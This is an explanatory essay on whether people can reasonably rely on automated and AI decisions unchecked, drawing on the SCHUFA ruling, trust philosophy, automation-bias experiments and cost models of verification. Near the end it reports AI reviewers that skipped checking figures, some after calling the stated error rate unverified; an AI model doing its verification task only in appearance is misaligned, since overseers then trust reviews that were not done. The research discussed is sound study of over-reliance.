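# Trusting Automated Decisions Without Verifying Them, and the Comparison with Regulated Medicines

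## What does trusting an automated decision without checking it involve?

Automated systems produce credit scores, fraud warnings, readings of medical scans and answers to everyday questions. Most people who act on these outputs cannot see how the system arrived at them. Whether they are being sensible is a question for philosophy, law and economics as much as for engineering. Medicines are a natural comparison, because people take tablets whose chemistry they do not understand, and hardly anyone thinks this foolish.

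A woman with high blood pressure takes an approved tablet that her doctor prescribed. She has read the name on the box and the dose, but she has not seen any trial results, could not describe what the drug does to her blood vessels, and does not yet know whether it will work for her. A self-employed man asks an AI chatbot whether he can deduct the cost of a home office from his tax bill. He gets a clear yes and a figure, which he puts on his return. He read the answer and thought it sounded right, but he has not opened the tax authority's guidance and has only a vague idea of how the chatbot works.

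### Who acts, and who lives with the result

Broadly, an automated decision is an output of a computer system, such as a score, label, recommendation or answer, that determines or nearly determines what someone does next. The law tends to use a narrower sense. Under Britain's *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, a decision is solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved in taking it, and significant if it has a legal or similarly weighty effect on the person concerned. The word "decision" may itself be read quite broadly. The British data protection regulator proposes that it cover "a conclusion or outcome", according to *Automated decision making*, a summary by the law firm Wiggin. The tax answer would probably still fall outside the Act, because the man makes the decision himself and no organisation is using the answer to decide anything about him. The broad sense is more useful here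 because he may rely on the chatbot as heavily as any bank relies on a credit score.

The man with the tax bill is an end-user, meaning a person who acts on a system's output without having built or tested the system. He also bears the consequences of acting on it, but often someone else does. For example, when a loan officer refuses a loan because of a system's output, the applicant bears the consequences.

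A woman called OQ in the court papers applied to a German bank for a loan. As TLT's *SCHUFA case* recounts, the bank turned her down on the basis of a credit score from SCHUFA, a German credit reference agency. The bank was the end-user, and SCHUFA was the provider, the organisation that builds or supplies the system and has to answer for it. OQ was the decision subject, the person the decision was about. The bank, not OQ, had chosen the scoring system. When she asked about the score, SCHUFA told her what it was and outlined its methods. It cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose which factors it used or how it weighted them, according to Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*.

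Her complaint reached the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU). SCHUFA had only supplied a score, and the bank had formally made the decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU nevertheless held that producing the score can itself be an automated decision when a lender draws strongly on it. The legal blog Verfassungsblog (2023) explained that the ruling depended heavily on the finding that a poor score led to refusal "in almost all cases", so the bank's staff made little difference to the outcome.

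The case also shows why "should people trust automated decisions?" is a slightly muddled question, since the person relying on a decision may not be the person it affects. The bank relied on the score and could, in principle, compare past scores with its own records of who had repaid. OQ was affected by the score without relying on it, and she needed an explanation and a way to contest the result. Good grounds for the bank's confidence would not automatically have given her either.

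### Output, process and credentials

There are three different things that a careful person might check before acting on a system's output.

The most direct check is whether the output is right. In the strict sense, verifying it means comparing it with evidence that does not come from the system, so asking the chatbot whether it is sure does not count. Sometimes this takes seconds. Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues, in *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, mention that in March 2023 one of them asked both Google Search and ChatGPT when Leonardo painted the Mona Lisa. Google's answer was 1503 and ChatGPT's was 1802. Chatbots have improved enormously since then, but the example still illustrates an easy check. The answer to the home-office question is harder to verify, because the man would have to find the right rule, understand it and apply it to his own circumstances,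 which is roughly the work he had hoped to avoid.

A person might instead check how the system produced its answer. The obstacle is opacity, which means that people cannot follow the system's route from input to output. SCHUFA's staff presumably knew which factors went into OQ's score, but the company kept them secret. With a large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, secrecy is only one cause of opacity. Heersmink and colleagues describe most users as facing a double black box, since they can see neither the training data nor the workings of the algorithm. Training adjusts a vast set of numerical weights until the model predicts text well, and publishing those weights would not tell a taxpayer why the chatbot answered yes. Heersmink and colleagues add that a fluent conversation can feel transparent while the system's workings stay hidden, which makes it harder for people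 to trust the system only as much as it deserves.

That leaves the system's credentials. A person can look into who tested the system, on what, and with what result, and who is responsible for it if it fails. This doesn't require understanding the system or redoing its work.

Trusting something "without verifying it" usually means checking neither the output nor the process that produced it. People may still have looked at the credentials, and how carefully they did so matters a great deal. Two patients may know equally little about pharmacology, but the one who buys tablets from a licensed pharmacy has better reason to trust them than the one who buys them from a stranger in a car park.

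### Trust and reliance

The man may trust the chatbot, or he may only rely on it. Philosophers distinguish the two, though everyday English hardly does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* explains that to rely on something is to plan on its happening, which a person can do while having doubts. People rely on chairs and alarm clocks, but trust seems to need something more.

Annette Baier's *Trust and Antitrust* (1986) gives the classic account of trust as the kind of dependence that leaves a person open to being let down. Immanuel Kant's habits were so regular that his neighbours used him as a clock. Baier writes that if he had slept in one morning, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, still less betrayed them. She also describes a local shop where somebody has poisoned the food. Customers who have stopped trusting the shop may still have to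 rely on it, counting on the new security guards and the shopkeeper's interest in his profits.

For Baier, the difference is that the person who trusts depends on the other's good will towards them. Critics have found this too strong, because people seem to trust strangers without supposing that the strangers wish them well, and too weak, because a confidence trickster depends on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. The University of St Andrews' *Prof. Katherine Hawley on Trust, Distrust, and Commitment* summarises Hawley's alternative, in which trusting someone to do something means believing that they have a commitment to do it and relying on them to follow through. The commitment can be unspoken. A doctor has a commitment to look after a patient's health but not to prescribe whatever the patient asks for, so refusing a request for opioids does not make the doctor untrustworthy.

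Hawley observes in *Trustworthy Groups and Organisations* that it makes no sense to resent a leaking tent, though one might resent the person who promised to mend it. A chatbot seems to be like the tent, and its provider like the person who made the promise. A company can promise to test its product and correct its faults without feeling any warmth towards its customers.

Most providers are organisations, however, and Hawley argues that we can make sense of most of our dealings with organisations by asking only whether they are reliable. She leaves it open whether a company can be trustworthy in the way a friend can. If it cannot, "trusting the provider" may mean only expecting it to perform and having some recourse when it does not, and that might be enough for a man with a wrong tax return.

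Reliance can also be perfectly reasonable where trust is absent. Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, imagines a slapdash tax adviser whose boss regularly audits his work. The client knows that the adviser is careless, so she does not trust him, but she has good reason to rely on his figures. (Pritchard's own conclusion is that generative AI does not merit even the trust we give to objects, however often it is right.)

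*Caveat Usor*, a philosophical paper on vigilance towards AI, extends trust beyond people by defining it more loosely, as no longer questioning whether a thing is doing its job. The paper argues that one can trust an AI system in this sense, provided one stays ready to question it again when something looks wrong. Actively hunting for faults would be incompatible with trusting it. Much of the disagreement over whether trust belongs only between people is about the word. Still, it is clearer to keep "trust" in its full sense for those whom one can hold to a commitment, and to speak of relying on the system.

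### Depending on people who know better

Hardwig (1985), in *Epistemic Dependence*, gives the best-known argument that unverified reliance is not a lapse or a sign of laziness. He believes, without having evidence, that smoking causes lung cancer, that his car keeps stalling because the carburettor needs rebuilding, and that his irregular heartbeat has a particular cause. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but life is too short to do it for all of them.

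Hardwig thinks such beliefs can be rational. Suppose an expert, A, has good reasons to believe a claim, and a layperson, B, has good reasons to believe that A has them. B's reasons concern A's training and inquiry, and add nothing to the evidence for the claim itself. B may be unable to repeat A's inquiry, assess it, or even understand it. For example, B might hear from a cancer researcher that laetrile, a supposed remedy, does not cure cancer. Hardwig argues that if B's belief were irrational, we would have to say that the more a society knows, the less rational its members become. He adds that a person who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder beliefs.

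Experts also rely on work they haven't checked. Hardwig's main example is a physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the analysis took more years. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues had arrived at a given number in the paper.

B can check up on A by asking other experts, as when a patient asks several doctors about the local cardiologists, but this only lengthens the chain of dependence. B can also ask whether A has a financial interest in the answer or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig notes that such questions matter more to laypeople than to A's peers, who can test the argument directly. These checks on credentials can fail. B may fall for a fraud, and when the best experts disagree, B may have no rational way to choose between them.

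Hardwig's account requires a chain of authority to end with someone who actually possesses the evidence. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, applies this condition to AI systems, which may in turn draw on other AI systems. For the home-office deduction, the chain may not end with such a person. Accountants wrote some of the text that the model learned from, but quite possibly no human being has ever considered this man's question. Somebody may instead have a different sort of evidence, that the system got most questions like his right when they tested it. Whether that is an adequate substitute is an important and disputed question. The fact that he did not check the answer himself settles very little, because we still need to know what, if anything, made it reasonable for him not to.

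### When experience does not teach

People can learn from experience which restaurants are good, but experience is much less useful for judging automated systems when users cannot tell how good a decision was even after relying on it. Economists call products and services whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use credence goods.

Car repair is the standard example. A mechanic tells Hardwig that the carburettor needs rebuilding, rebuilds it, and the car runs. Hardwig can't tell whether a cheaper repair would have been enough, because he never knew what was wrong. If the mechanic instead does too little, the fault may return months later and look like a new one. *Reputation-Driven Adoption and Avoidance of Algorithmic Decision Aids in Credence Goods Markets* (Erlei and Meub, 2024) cites field experiments that point to under-treatment, or insufficient repair, in around 75% of cases.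 Customers cannot punish bad work they don't recognise, so experts have little incentive to improve.

Reputation helps, but concern for it can also discourage experts from using tools that would make them more accurate. In one of Erlei and Meub's online experiments, experts competed for clients who could not see how able each expert was. The weaker experts received a correct diagnosis half the time and the abler ones three-quarters of the time. After ten rounds, any of them could rent an algorithmic aid that raised accuracy to up to 90%. The abler experts were much less likely to rent it. In a second experiment, this reluctance came from experts who thought that clients would take the aid as a sign of low ability. This was a small artificial market with stakes of a few dollars, but sellers have the same incentive to look good wherever buyers cannot see quality.

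The tax answer is similar. The man files his return and hears nothing. His figure may be right, or he may have claimed too little and might never be told, or he may have claimed too much and an inspector will find the error in three years. The patient is a little better off, since she can measure her blood pressure at home. But she cannot tell how much of any fall is due to the tablet, and she will never know whether it prevented a stroke.

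Her reliance on the tablet still seems reasonable. She cannot follow the chemistry or verify that the drug will work for her, but competent people have tested it, a regulator has examined their results, and the manufacturer is accountable for it. The argument is that if an automated system had the same kind of backing, its users could reasonably act on its answers without checking each one or knowing how the system works.

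## Do end-users check automated decisions, and can they?

The man with the home-office deduction could have checked the tax authority's guidance before he filed his return. If most people made checks like this and caught most of the mistakes, there would be little need for a provider or a regulator to vouch for the system. The evidence suggests that people check much less than this, and that they often miss errors even when they do.

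Psychologists were studying automation bias, the tendency to accept automated output with too little scrutiny, long before there were chatbots. A person can show this bias by following a wrong recommendation, or by overlooking a problem because the machine raised no alarm. It can be hard to tell how much scrutiny is too little. Someone who follows a very reliable system will sometimes make an error by following it, and that alone doesn't prove that they should have checked more carefully, since checking takes time and effort.

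### What people say, and what use teaches them

Surveys are much better at measuring how many people use AI than what they do with its answers. The Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February 2026. About half used chatbots, roughly a quarter used them every day, and about four in ten used them to search for information. Six in ten said they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Another one in ten weren't sure whether they had, and people who don't know that AI wrote a summary are unlikely to have checked it for that reason.

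In the same survey, about six in ten adults were not confident that US companies would develop and use AI responsibly, and 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate it effectively. Many people who avoided chatbots gave possible inaccuracy as a reason. Most chatbot users were at least somewhat confident in their ability to use them.

None of this measures whether people check AI output. A person can distrust AI companies in general and still copy a chatbot's figure into a tax return, and people who say they are careful may not be. The link between use and trust is also hard to interpret. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) cites a poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, in which one in three people used AI for health advice and heavier users were more likely to trust it. Heavier users may have learned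 from experience that the advice was good, or they may have used AI more because they already trusted it, and learned little from the experience.

A small pilot study gives some reason to suspect that people may learn very little about a system's accuracy from using it. Springer, Hollis and Whittaker (2018), in *Dice in the Black Box*, asked volunteers to write about three recent events that had affected them emotionally. As they typed, a gauge on the screen moved a little up or down at random for each word of more than four characters. The volunteers believed that an intelligent algorithm was reading the mood of their writing. When they rated its accuracy from one to seven, the median rating was five, or "slightly accurate".

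Many of them had tested the gauge. One typed "father" and then "trust", saw it go up both times, and inferred that the algorithm associated both words with good things. Others made excuses for it when it seemed to be wrong. "I did not give it enough to work with," one wrote. Springer and colleagues attribute this partly to confirmation bias, since people had heard that the gauge was intelligent and looked for signs that it was.

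Only 12 people took part, four of whom the researchers knew and used to fix problems with the set-up, so the rating itself means little. But nobody is better placed than the writers to know their own moods, and the gauge had no accuracy. If people can use and test such a gauge and still be fairly satisfied, user satisfaction is weak evidence that a system works.

### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

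The simplest way to test whether people catch errors is to plant wrong answers, so that researchers know which answers are wrong. Shaw and Nave (2026) did this in three experiments with 1,372 people and 9,593 attempts at puzzles, reported in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. They registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to select favorable results afterwards.

The seven puzzles each had a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The ball costs five cents, but most people first think it costs 10 cents, which would bring the total to $1.20. The survey included a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, that participants could consult or ignore. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to about half the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to the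 rest, each with a short, confident rationale.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot, which they consulted on a little over half of the puzzles. In the third, everyone could use the chatbot on all but one of the puzzles, and Shaw and Nave offered some people money and feedback. The table gives the share of puzzles people got right.

| Shaw and Nave | No chatbot | Chatbot set to be right | Chatbot set to be wrong |
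|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Third experiment, no payment or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, payment and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

Press reports have said that people accepted the wrong answers about 73% or about 80% of the time, and both figures come from the paper. In the first experiment, people who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong accepted its answer 79.8% of the time. The lower figure, 73.2%, pools all the experiments, including those in which people worked against the clock or for money. In the pooled results, people rejected the wrong answer and solved the puzzle 19.7% of the time, and rejected it but still got the puzzle wrong 7.1% of the time. All these percentages exclude the many puzzles on which people never consulted the chatbot.

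These rates probably overstate how often the chatbot misled people. People working alone got more than half of the puzzles wrong, presumably often by giving the same tempting answer, so some of those who "accepted" the chatbot's error would have made it anyway. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% avoids that problem, but it understates the effect on people who consulted the chatbot because the average includes those who didn't. Most worryingly, people who consulted the chatbot followed it 92.7% of the time when it was right, only 13 percentage points more often than when it was wrong.

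The chatbot also made people more confident. Those with access to it rated their confidence at 77.0 out of 100 on average, compared with 65.3 for those who worked alone, even though about half of its answers were wrong. People who happened to receive more wrong answers from it were not detectably less confident.

In the second experiment, some participants had only 30 seconds for each puzzle. They did worse overall, but they accepted the wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%), so haste doesn't seem to be the main reason people accepted them.

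Money and feedback made more of a difference. In the third experiment, some people earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether they were right. They rejected the chatbot's wrong answers 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for everyone else. They also became slightly more likely to follow it when it was right, so they were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Still, they solved far fewer puzzles with a wrong chatbot than they did alone. Shaw and Nave introduced the payment and the feedback together, so their separate effects are unknown. That matters for the man with the tax return, who has a good financial reason to get the answer right but may wait three years for any feedback.

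The puzzles are very different from most real uses of AI. Shaw told PsyPost (*High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*) that they are not "a complete map of AI use in the wild". The error rate is the most artificial part, because a chatbot that gets half the questions wrong is far worse than any good system. Yet even this chatbot seems to have done people slightly more good than harm. Averaging the results for right and wrong advice in the first experiment gives an accuracy of about 51%, compared with about 46% for people working alone. If people behaved the same way at other error rates, the chatbot would have needed to be right only a little over a third of the time to improve people's accuracy.

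In the experiments, people had trouble telling which answers to reject, even when errors were common. This does not show that relying on good systems is foolish. It is hard to predict what happens when errors are rare. People might check less carefully because they seldom find an error, or an occasional strange answer might stand out more.

### Physicians with training

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians, who might be expected to check more carefully because they know the subject and have a professional duty to get it right. Qazi and colleagues ran the trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All the physicians had completed 20 hours of training on AI, which covered what large language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

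Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six patients from written descriptions, and could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations alongside conventional sources. The recommendations were free of errors for 22 of the physicians. For the other 22, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six cases. About 70% of physicians in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's summary of the trial.

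Three other physicians scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group they were marking. The average score was 84.9% in the group with error-free advice and 73.3% in the group with the planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). The physicians' first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with the flawed advice. Only half of the cases contained errors, so the loss on those cases was presumably much larger than the average loss.

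The physicians who received wrong advice may have done worse simply because the information was wrong. A physician who reads a mistaken laboratory report will also do worse, but that doesn't show a bias in favour of laboratories. The trial's design doesn't rule this explanation out. Every physician could consult ChatGPT, so the trial compares good advice with bad advice and doesn't show how either group would have done alone. No group received the same errors from a textbook or a colleague, a comparison needed to show that physicians defer to AI in particular.

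But whether the effect is specific to machines may not matter much when judging if physicians can serve as a safety check on AI. These physicians had recently taken a course that included critical evaluation of AI output, and they still missed errors often enough to lower their scores. Since they had all taken the course, the trial can't show whether it helped. The result is consistent with earlier work on older kinds of AI. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology*, a viewpoint article, cites a study at several centres in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell by 11.3% when they saw predictions from a systematically biased model.

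The Pakistani team then tested a remedy. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 physicians with AI training six vignettes and optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors planted in the advice for three. Half saw only the advice. The others also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, along with a numerical rating and a red, amber or green light for the advice on each case. This second group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

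This is encouraging, though the interval is wide and the true benefit could be quite small. Qazi and colleagues call the signals a nudge, which usually means a small change in how a choice is presented that people are free to ignore. But the traffic light averaged the ratings of three language models from different families, so it gave physicians a second opinion as well as a reminder to be careful. Part of the checking was already done for them, with evidence that did not come from ChatGPT.

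The planted errors may have made this method look better than it is. The researchers had inserted them into ChatGPT's recommendations, so the other three models had no particular reason to share them. When a language model produces an error itself, perhaps because a case is unusual or the published literature is misleading, other models may well make the same error and show a green light.

### Whether explanations expose errors

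Many people suggest that AI systems should explain their answers so that people can notice bad reasoning. (Whether someone needs an explanation to be justified in believing an answer is a separate question.) Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this suggestion on laypeople and physicians in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

The 623 laypeople judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a nevus, an ordinary mole. They judged every photograph once with help from an AI system and once without. The researchers chose the photographs so that the system was right about ten of the 12. Some people saw only the system's prediction and its confidence level. Others also saw a heat map of the areas that influenced the prediction, a set of similar images, or a written explanation from a language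 model.

Overall, the AI raised laypeople's accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1 percentage points among people who saw a written explanation and by 14.6 among those who saw only the prediction, so the explanations do not appear to have helped people notice errors. When the AI was right, accuracy rose by 13.4 points with the explanation and by 8.6 without it. People seem to have treated the explanation as a further reason to agree, even when dermatologists had rated it as poor.

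A layperson would understandably struggle to spot these errors. Xu and colleagues found that the explanations cited genuine signs of melanoma that were only partly present or hard to make out, and rarely invented anything. In one case the system mistook an abnormal but benign mole for a melanoma, and the explanation cited a mismatch between the mole's two halves. Asymmetry is a warning sign, and a person who has never had to weigh it against anything else has no obvious reason to object.

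Even so, people given written explanations improved more overall (7.7 points) than people given only predictions (4.8 points), because the AI was right five times out of six. On these figures, written explanations would help more than predictions alone if the AI was right more than about 58% of the time, assuming people reacted the same way. The explanations made people defer more to a system that was usually right, which is a real benefit, but not the one explanations are supposed to provide.

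The 153 primary care physicians had the harder task of naming the skin disease in each photograph without a list of options. On their own, their first answer was right only 11.5% of the time. The AI improved this by 21.5 percentage points. When the AI was wrong, it hardly affected their accuracy, whichever explanation they saw. Xu said in *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's biomedical informatics department, that experts can test an explanation against what they already know, whereas for a less experienced person it may become part of the evidence.

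That is plausible, but the physicians' result supports it less than it appears to. The physicians got only about one case in nine right on their own, so they had very little accuracy to lose. A physician who was already wrong and then adopted the AI's bad advice would still be wrong, and so would appear unaffected. A comparison with 320 medical students on the same task is more persuasive. The share of people who were right only when the AI was right was about seven percentage points higher among the students than among the physicians, so experience does seem to offer some protection.

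Written explanations gave the physicians a better sense of which answers to doubt. Without the AI, their confidence was almost unrelated to whether they were right (a correlation of 0.08). With written explanations, the correlation was 0.49. This is useful because a physician who doubts a diagnosis can order a biopsy or ask a colleague. However, physicians who saw explanations were no more accurate than those who saw only the prediction, and may have been slightly less accurate.

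The timing of the AI's suggestion may matter too. Some participants saw it before they had made up their own minds. Among physicians with written explanations, this raised by 19 percentage points the share who were right only when the AI was right. But it had no detectable effect on overall accuracy, so the case for making people commit to an answer first is only suggestive.

Other studies indicate that much depends on the kind of explanation. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* examines how different formats affect physicians in radiology. In the study, 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 real cases, according to the trade-press summary *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*. A list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. Step-by-step reasoning helped them most, possibly because a radiologist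 can compare each step with the scan.

Explanations can sometimes help laypeople as well. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension of radiology* (2025) found that, on tasks where both the AI and unaided participants were wrong, the explanation of the AI's wrong answer moved people towards the right one. The researchers suggest that it prompted people to reflect on their own judgement. But the skin-lesion results suggest that it would be unwise to count on explanations to expose errors to people without training.

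### Willingness and ability

Laziness is part of the explanation. Anyone can check an answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle with a few seconds of addition, yet most people who got a wrong answer to a puzzle of this kind from the chatbot did not reject it. Payment and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected bad advice, so many of them could have done better. People also vary a great deal in their willingness to check. In Shaw and Nave's second experiment, 170 of the 485 participants used the chatbot once or not at all. In the first, people who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers.

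Employers and designers can therefore increase users' willingness to check automated decisions, at least where the stakes are clear and people soon find out whether they were right. Doing so may not always be worth the effort, since a person who uses an excellent system for trivial questions has little reason to check each answer.

Ability is harder to improve, because catching an error usually takes some knowledge that did not come from the system, and extra effort doesn't help people who lack it. The volunteers with the mood gauge were willing to test it, but they didn't know what a fair test would look like. In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, people with money at stake and immediate feedback still got about a third of the puzzles wrong when they had to work alone.

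People tend to consult a system about the things they know least about, which is also where they are least able to check it. Xu told Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, that the people who could benefit most from AI are often the ones most likely to be misled by it. Xu and colleagues found signs of this among their laypeople. Those who were never right when the AI was wrong had scored 65.8% without its help, while the rest had scored 72.5%. Each person saw only two wrong predictions, so this is a crude way to sort people and will have caught some who were merely bad at the task. But the physicians showed the same pattern more strongly.

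The man with the tax return is in a similar position. He may be willing to check, because it is his own money. But if the chatbot is wrong about the home office, its answer will probably still be fluent and cite a real rule, and he doesn't know enough tax law to spot the mistake. An explanation may make him more confident without helping him find it.

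## When is it rational to rely on a decision without checking it?

Checking takes time, and it can also do harm, because people sometimes talk themselves out of a correct answer. A simple model weighs these costs against the benefit. Let p be the chance that the output is wrong, d the chance that a check catches an error, and f the chance that a check wrongly overturns a correct output. L is the loss from acting on a wrong decision, and c is the cost of checking. Checking pays when

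p·d·L − (1 − p)·f·L > c

Here p·d·L is the average loss that checking prevents, and (1 − p)·f·L is the average loss that it causes.

Suppose the chatbot gets 2% of questions like the home-office one wrong, and a mistake costs $1,000. A layperson who catches half of all errors but wrongly rejects 1% of correct answers prevents an average of $10 in losses per question and causes $9.80, a net gain of 20 cents before counting the time spent checking. An accountant who catches 90% of errors and wrongly rejects only 0.1% of correct answers gains about $17. The table shows how these gains change with the error rate and the stakes.

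| Average gain before the cost of checking | 2% wrong, $1,000 at stake | 10% wrong, $1,000 at stake | 2% wrong, $100,000 at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lay checker | $0.20 | $41.00 | $20 |
| Expert checker | $17.02 | $89.10 | $1,702 |

Given the figures in the first column, the man with the tax return was right not to spend half an hour reading the guidance. If the chatbot were wrong 10% of the time, the half-hour would probably have been worth it.

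The lay checker's 20 cents is also very close to zero. If the error rate were a little below 2%, his false alarms would cost more than he saved by catching errors, so checking would make him worse off even if it were free. Higher stakes would increase the loss. For the accountant, checking starts to do more harm than good when the error rate falls below about 0.1%.

False alarms are a real problem. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who could override an algorithm's bail recommendations. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat it on both accuracy and fairness. The value of a human check depends heavily on who does it, and the experiments on chatbot users suggest that a layperson may catch fewer than half of all errors.

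The formula assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same, which is often false. A person who doubts an output can often pause or ask someone else, so a false alarm may cause only a delay. Suppose an automated system proposes to delete a firm's records. Deleting them by mistake would cost $100,000, while holding off needlessly would cost $100. Even the lay checker then gains about $999 on average by checking. Irreversible decisions often have this kind of imbalance. Averages also understate the case for checking when a single loss would be ruinous, for the same reason that people sensibly pay more for fire insurance than they expect to get back.

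### How much to check, and for whom

People can also choose how long to check. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, treats checking as a search that becomes less rewarding the longer it goes on. In one example, an error takes an average of five minutes to find and ten minutes to repair, but ten hours to undo if nobody catches it. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. A worker facing a higher error rate should keep looking until the chance that the draft contains an undetected error falls to 0.85%. That takes about 12 minutes if 10% of drafts are wrong and about four minutes if 2% are.

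The surprising implication is that a better system makes this worker faster, but the finished work has just as many errors in it as before. Quality improves only once the system is good enough to leave unchecked. (The result is exact only for the search pattern that Lijo assumes, though it holds approximately for some others.)

Misjudging the error rate can waste a lot of time. In the same example, a worker who thinks the system is ten times more reliable than it is may save about 12 minutes per draft but lose 33.5 minutes overall, once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A worker who thinks it is ten times less reliable loses only about seven minutes. So it seems better to trust the system too little than too much, at least where missed errors take this long to deal with.

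Lijo tested the idea on AI reviewers, which checked briefs drafted by another AI by looking up figures in company accounts. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained a wrong figure. When the reviewer knew this, it missed no errors. When its instructions put the rate at 3%, it looked up about seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained errors after review. Warning the reviewer to treat claims about the error rate as unverified hardly helped. In 26 of 40 reviews with the warning, it called the 3% rate unverified and then checked no figures. These results come from one model following explicit instructions about costs, so they are weak evidence about people.

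People may do a rougher version of the same calculation. Vasconcelos et al. (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit. If so, an explanation should reduce over-reliance only when it makes the answer easier to check, which may be why many explanations don't reduce it.

However, the person deciding whether a check is worthwhile may not be the one who bears the loss. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models a worker who weighs effort against personal rewards and penalties, while the employer has different stakes in the result. A worker who is neither biased nor mistaken can still check less than the employer would want. A small difference in the ability to spot errors can also determine whether a worker checks carefully or not at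 all. The decision subject is in an even worse position, because nothing guarantees that the loan officer will consider the loss to an applicant like OQ.

### How anyone could know the error rate

An ordinary user has no good way to estimate p. Someone has to test the system on cases with known answers, and even a perfect score is weaker evidence than one might expect.

If a system's true error rate is p, the chance that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. So after n tests without an error, 3/n is roughly the highest error rate consistent with the results at 95% confidence. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons, who might otherwise infer too much from a series of operations without an adverse event. For a chatbot, 300 correct answers in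 a row support only the claim that its error rate is below 1%. Supporting a claim of "under 0.1%" takes 3,000. A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

Drug safety specialists use the same rule when a trial turns up no cases of a suspected side effect. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to their methods, notes that the rule applies to subgroups too. If only 60 of the chatbot's 300 test questions were about home offices, a perfect score supports only the claim that its error rate is under 5% for questions like the taxpayer's.

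The tests must also be able to reveal errors. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who review medical studies, advises asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before drawing conclusions from a count of zero. If the people marking the chatbot's answers notice only half of its mistakes, 300 clean results support only the conclusion that its error rate is under 2%. The cases must be independent and representative of real use. We may learn little more from 300 rewordings of one question than from a single question, and textbook examples may be much easier than real taxpayers' questions.

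Using the 1% limit as the error rate in the cost model would be a mistake. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, a statistics paper, warns that such caution can backfire in later calculations. Someone who initially thought every error rate equally likely would expect a rate of about 0.33% after 300 cases without an error. On the earlier figures, an accountant's check is worth about $2 at that rate and $8 at 1%, so the choice of rate could determine whether the check is worth paying for. Other supposedly neutral starting assumptions give different estimates, and the paper recommends using whatever else is known about the problem.

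### Accuracy in one's own case

A system's overall accuracy can also be a very misleading guide to whether a particular output is correct. Suppose a bank's fraud detector flags 90% of fraudulent payments (its sensitivity) and clears 95% of honest ones (its specificity), and 1% of payments are fraudulent (the prevalence). Out of 10,000 payments, 100 are fraudulent, and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 495 of the 9,900 honest payments, so only 90 of its 585 warnings, or about 15%, are correct.

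The detector is still right about 95% of payments overall, although one that never flagged anything would be right about 99% of them. Only ten of the 9,415 payments it cleared are fraudulent, so p is about 0.1% for an all-clear, compared with 85% for a warning from the same system. The bank would be foolish to close someone's account because of an unchecked warning, but it has little reason to check the payments that the detector cleared.

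For very rare conditions, even thousands of tests may not show how likely a positive result is to be right. *The First Positive*, a paper on diagnostic testing, considers a condition that affects one person in 250,000. Every positive result is right if the test never gives a false positive, but only 4.9% are right if it gives an average of one per 13,000 healthy people. Yet a test with that false positive rate has a better than one-in-three chance of giving no false positives when tried on 13,000 healthy people.

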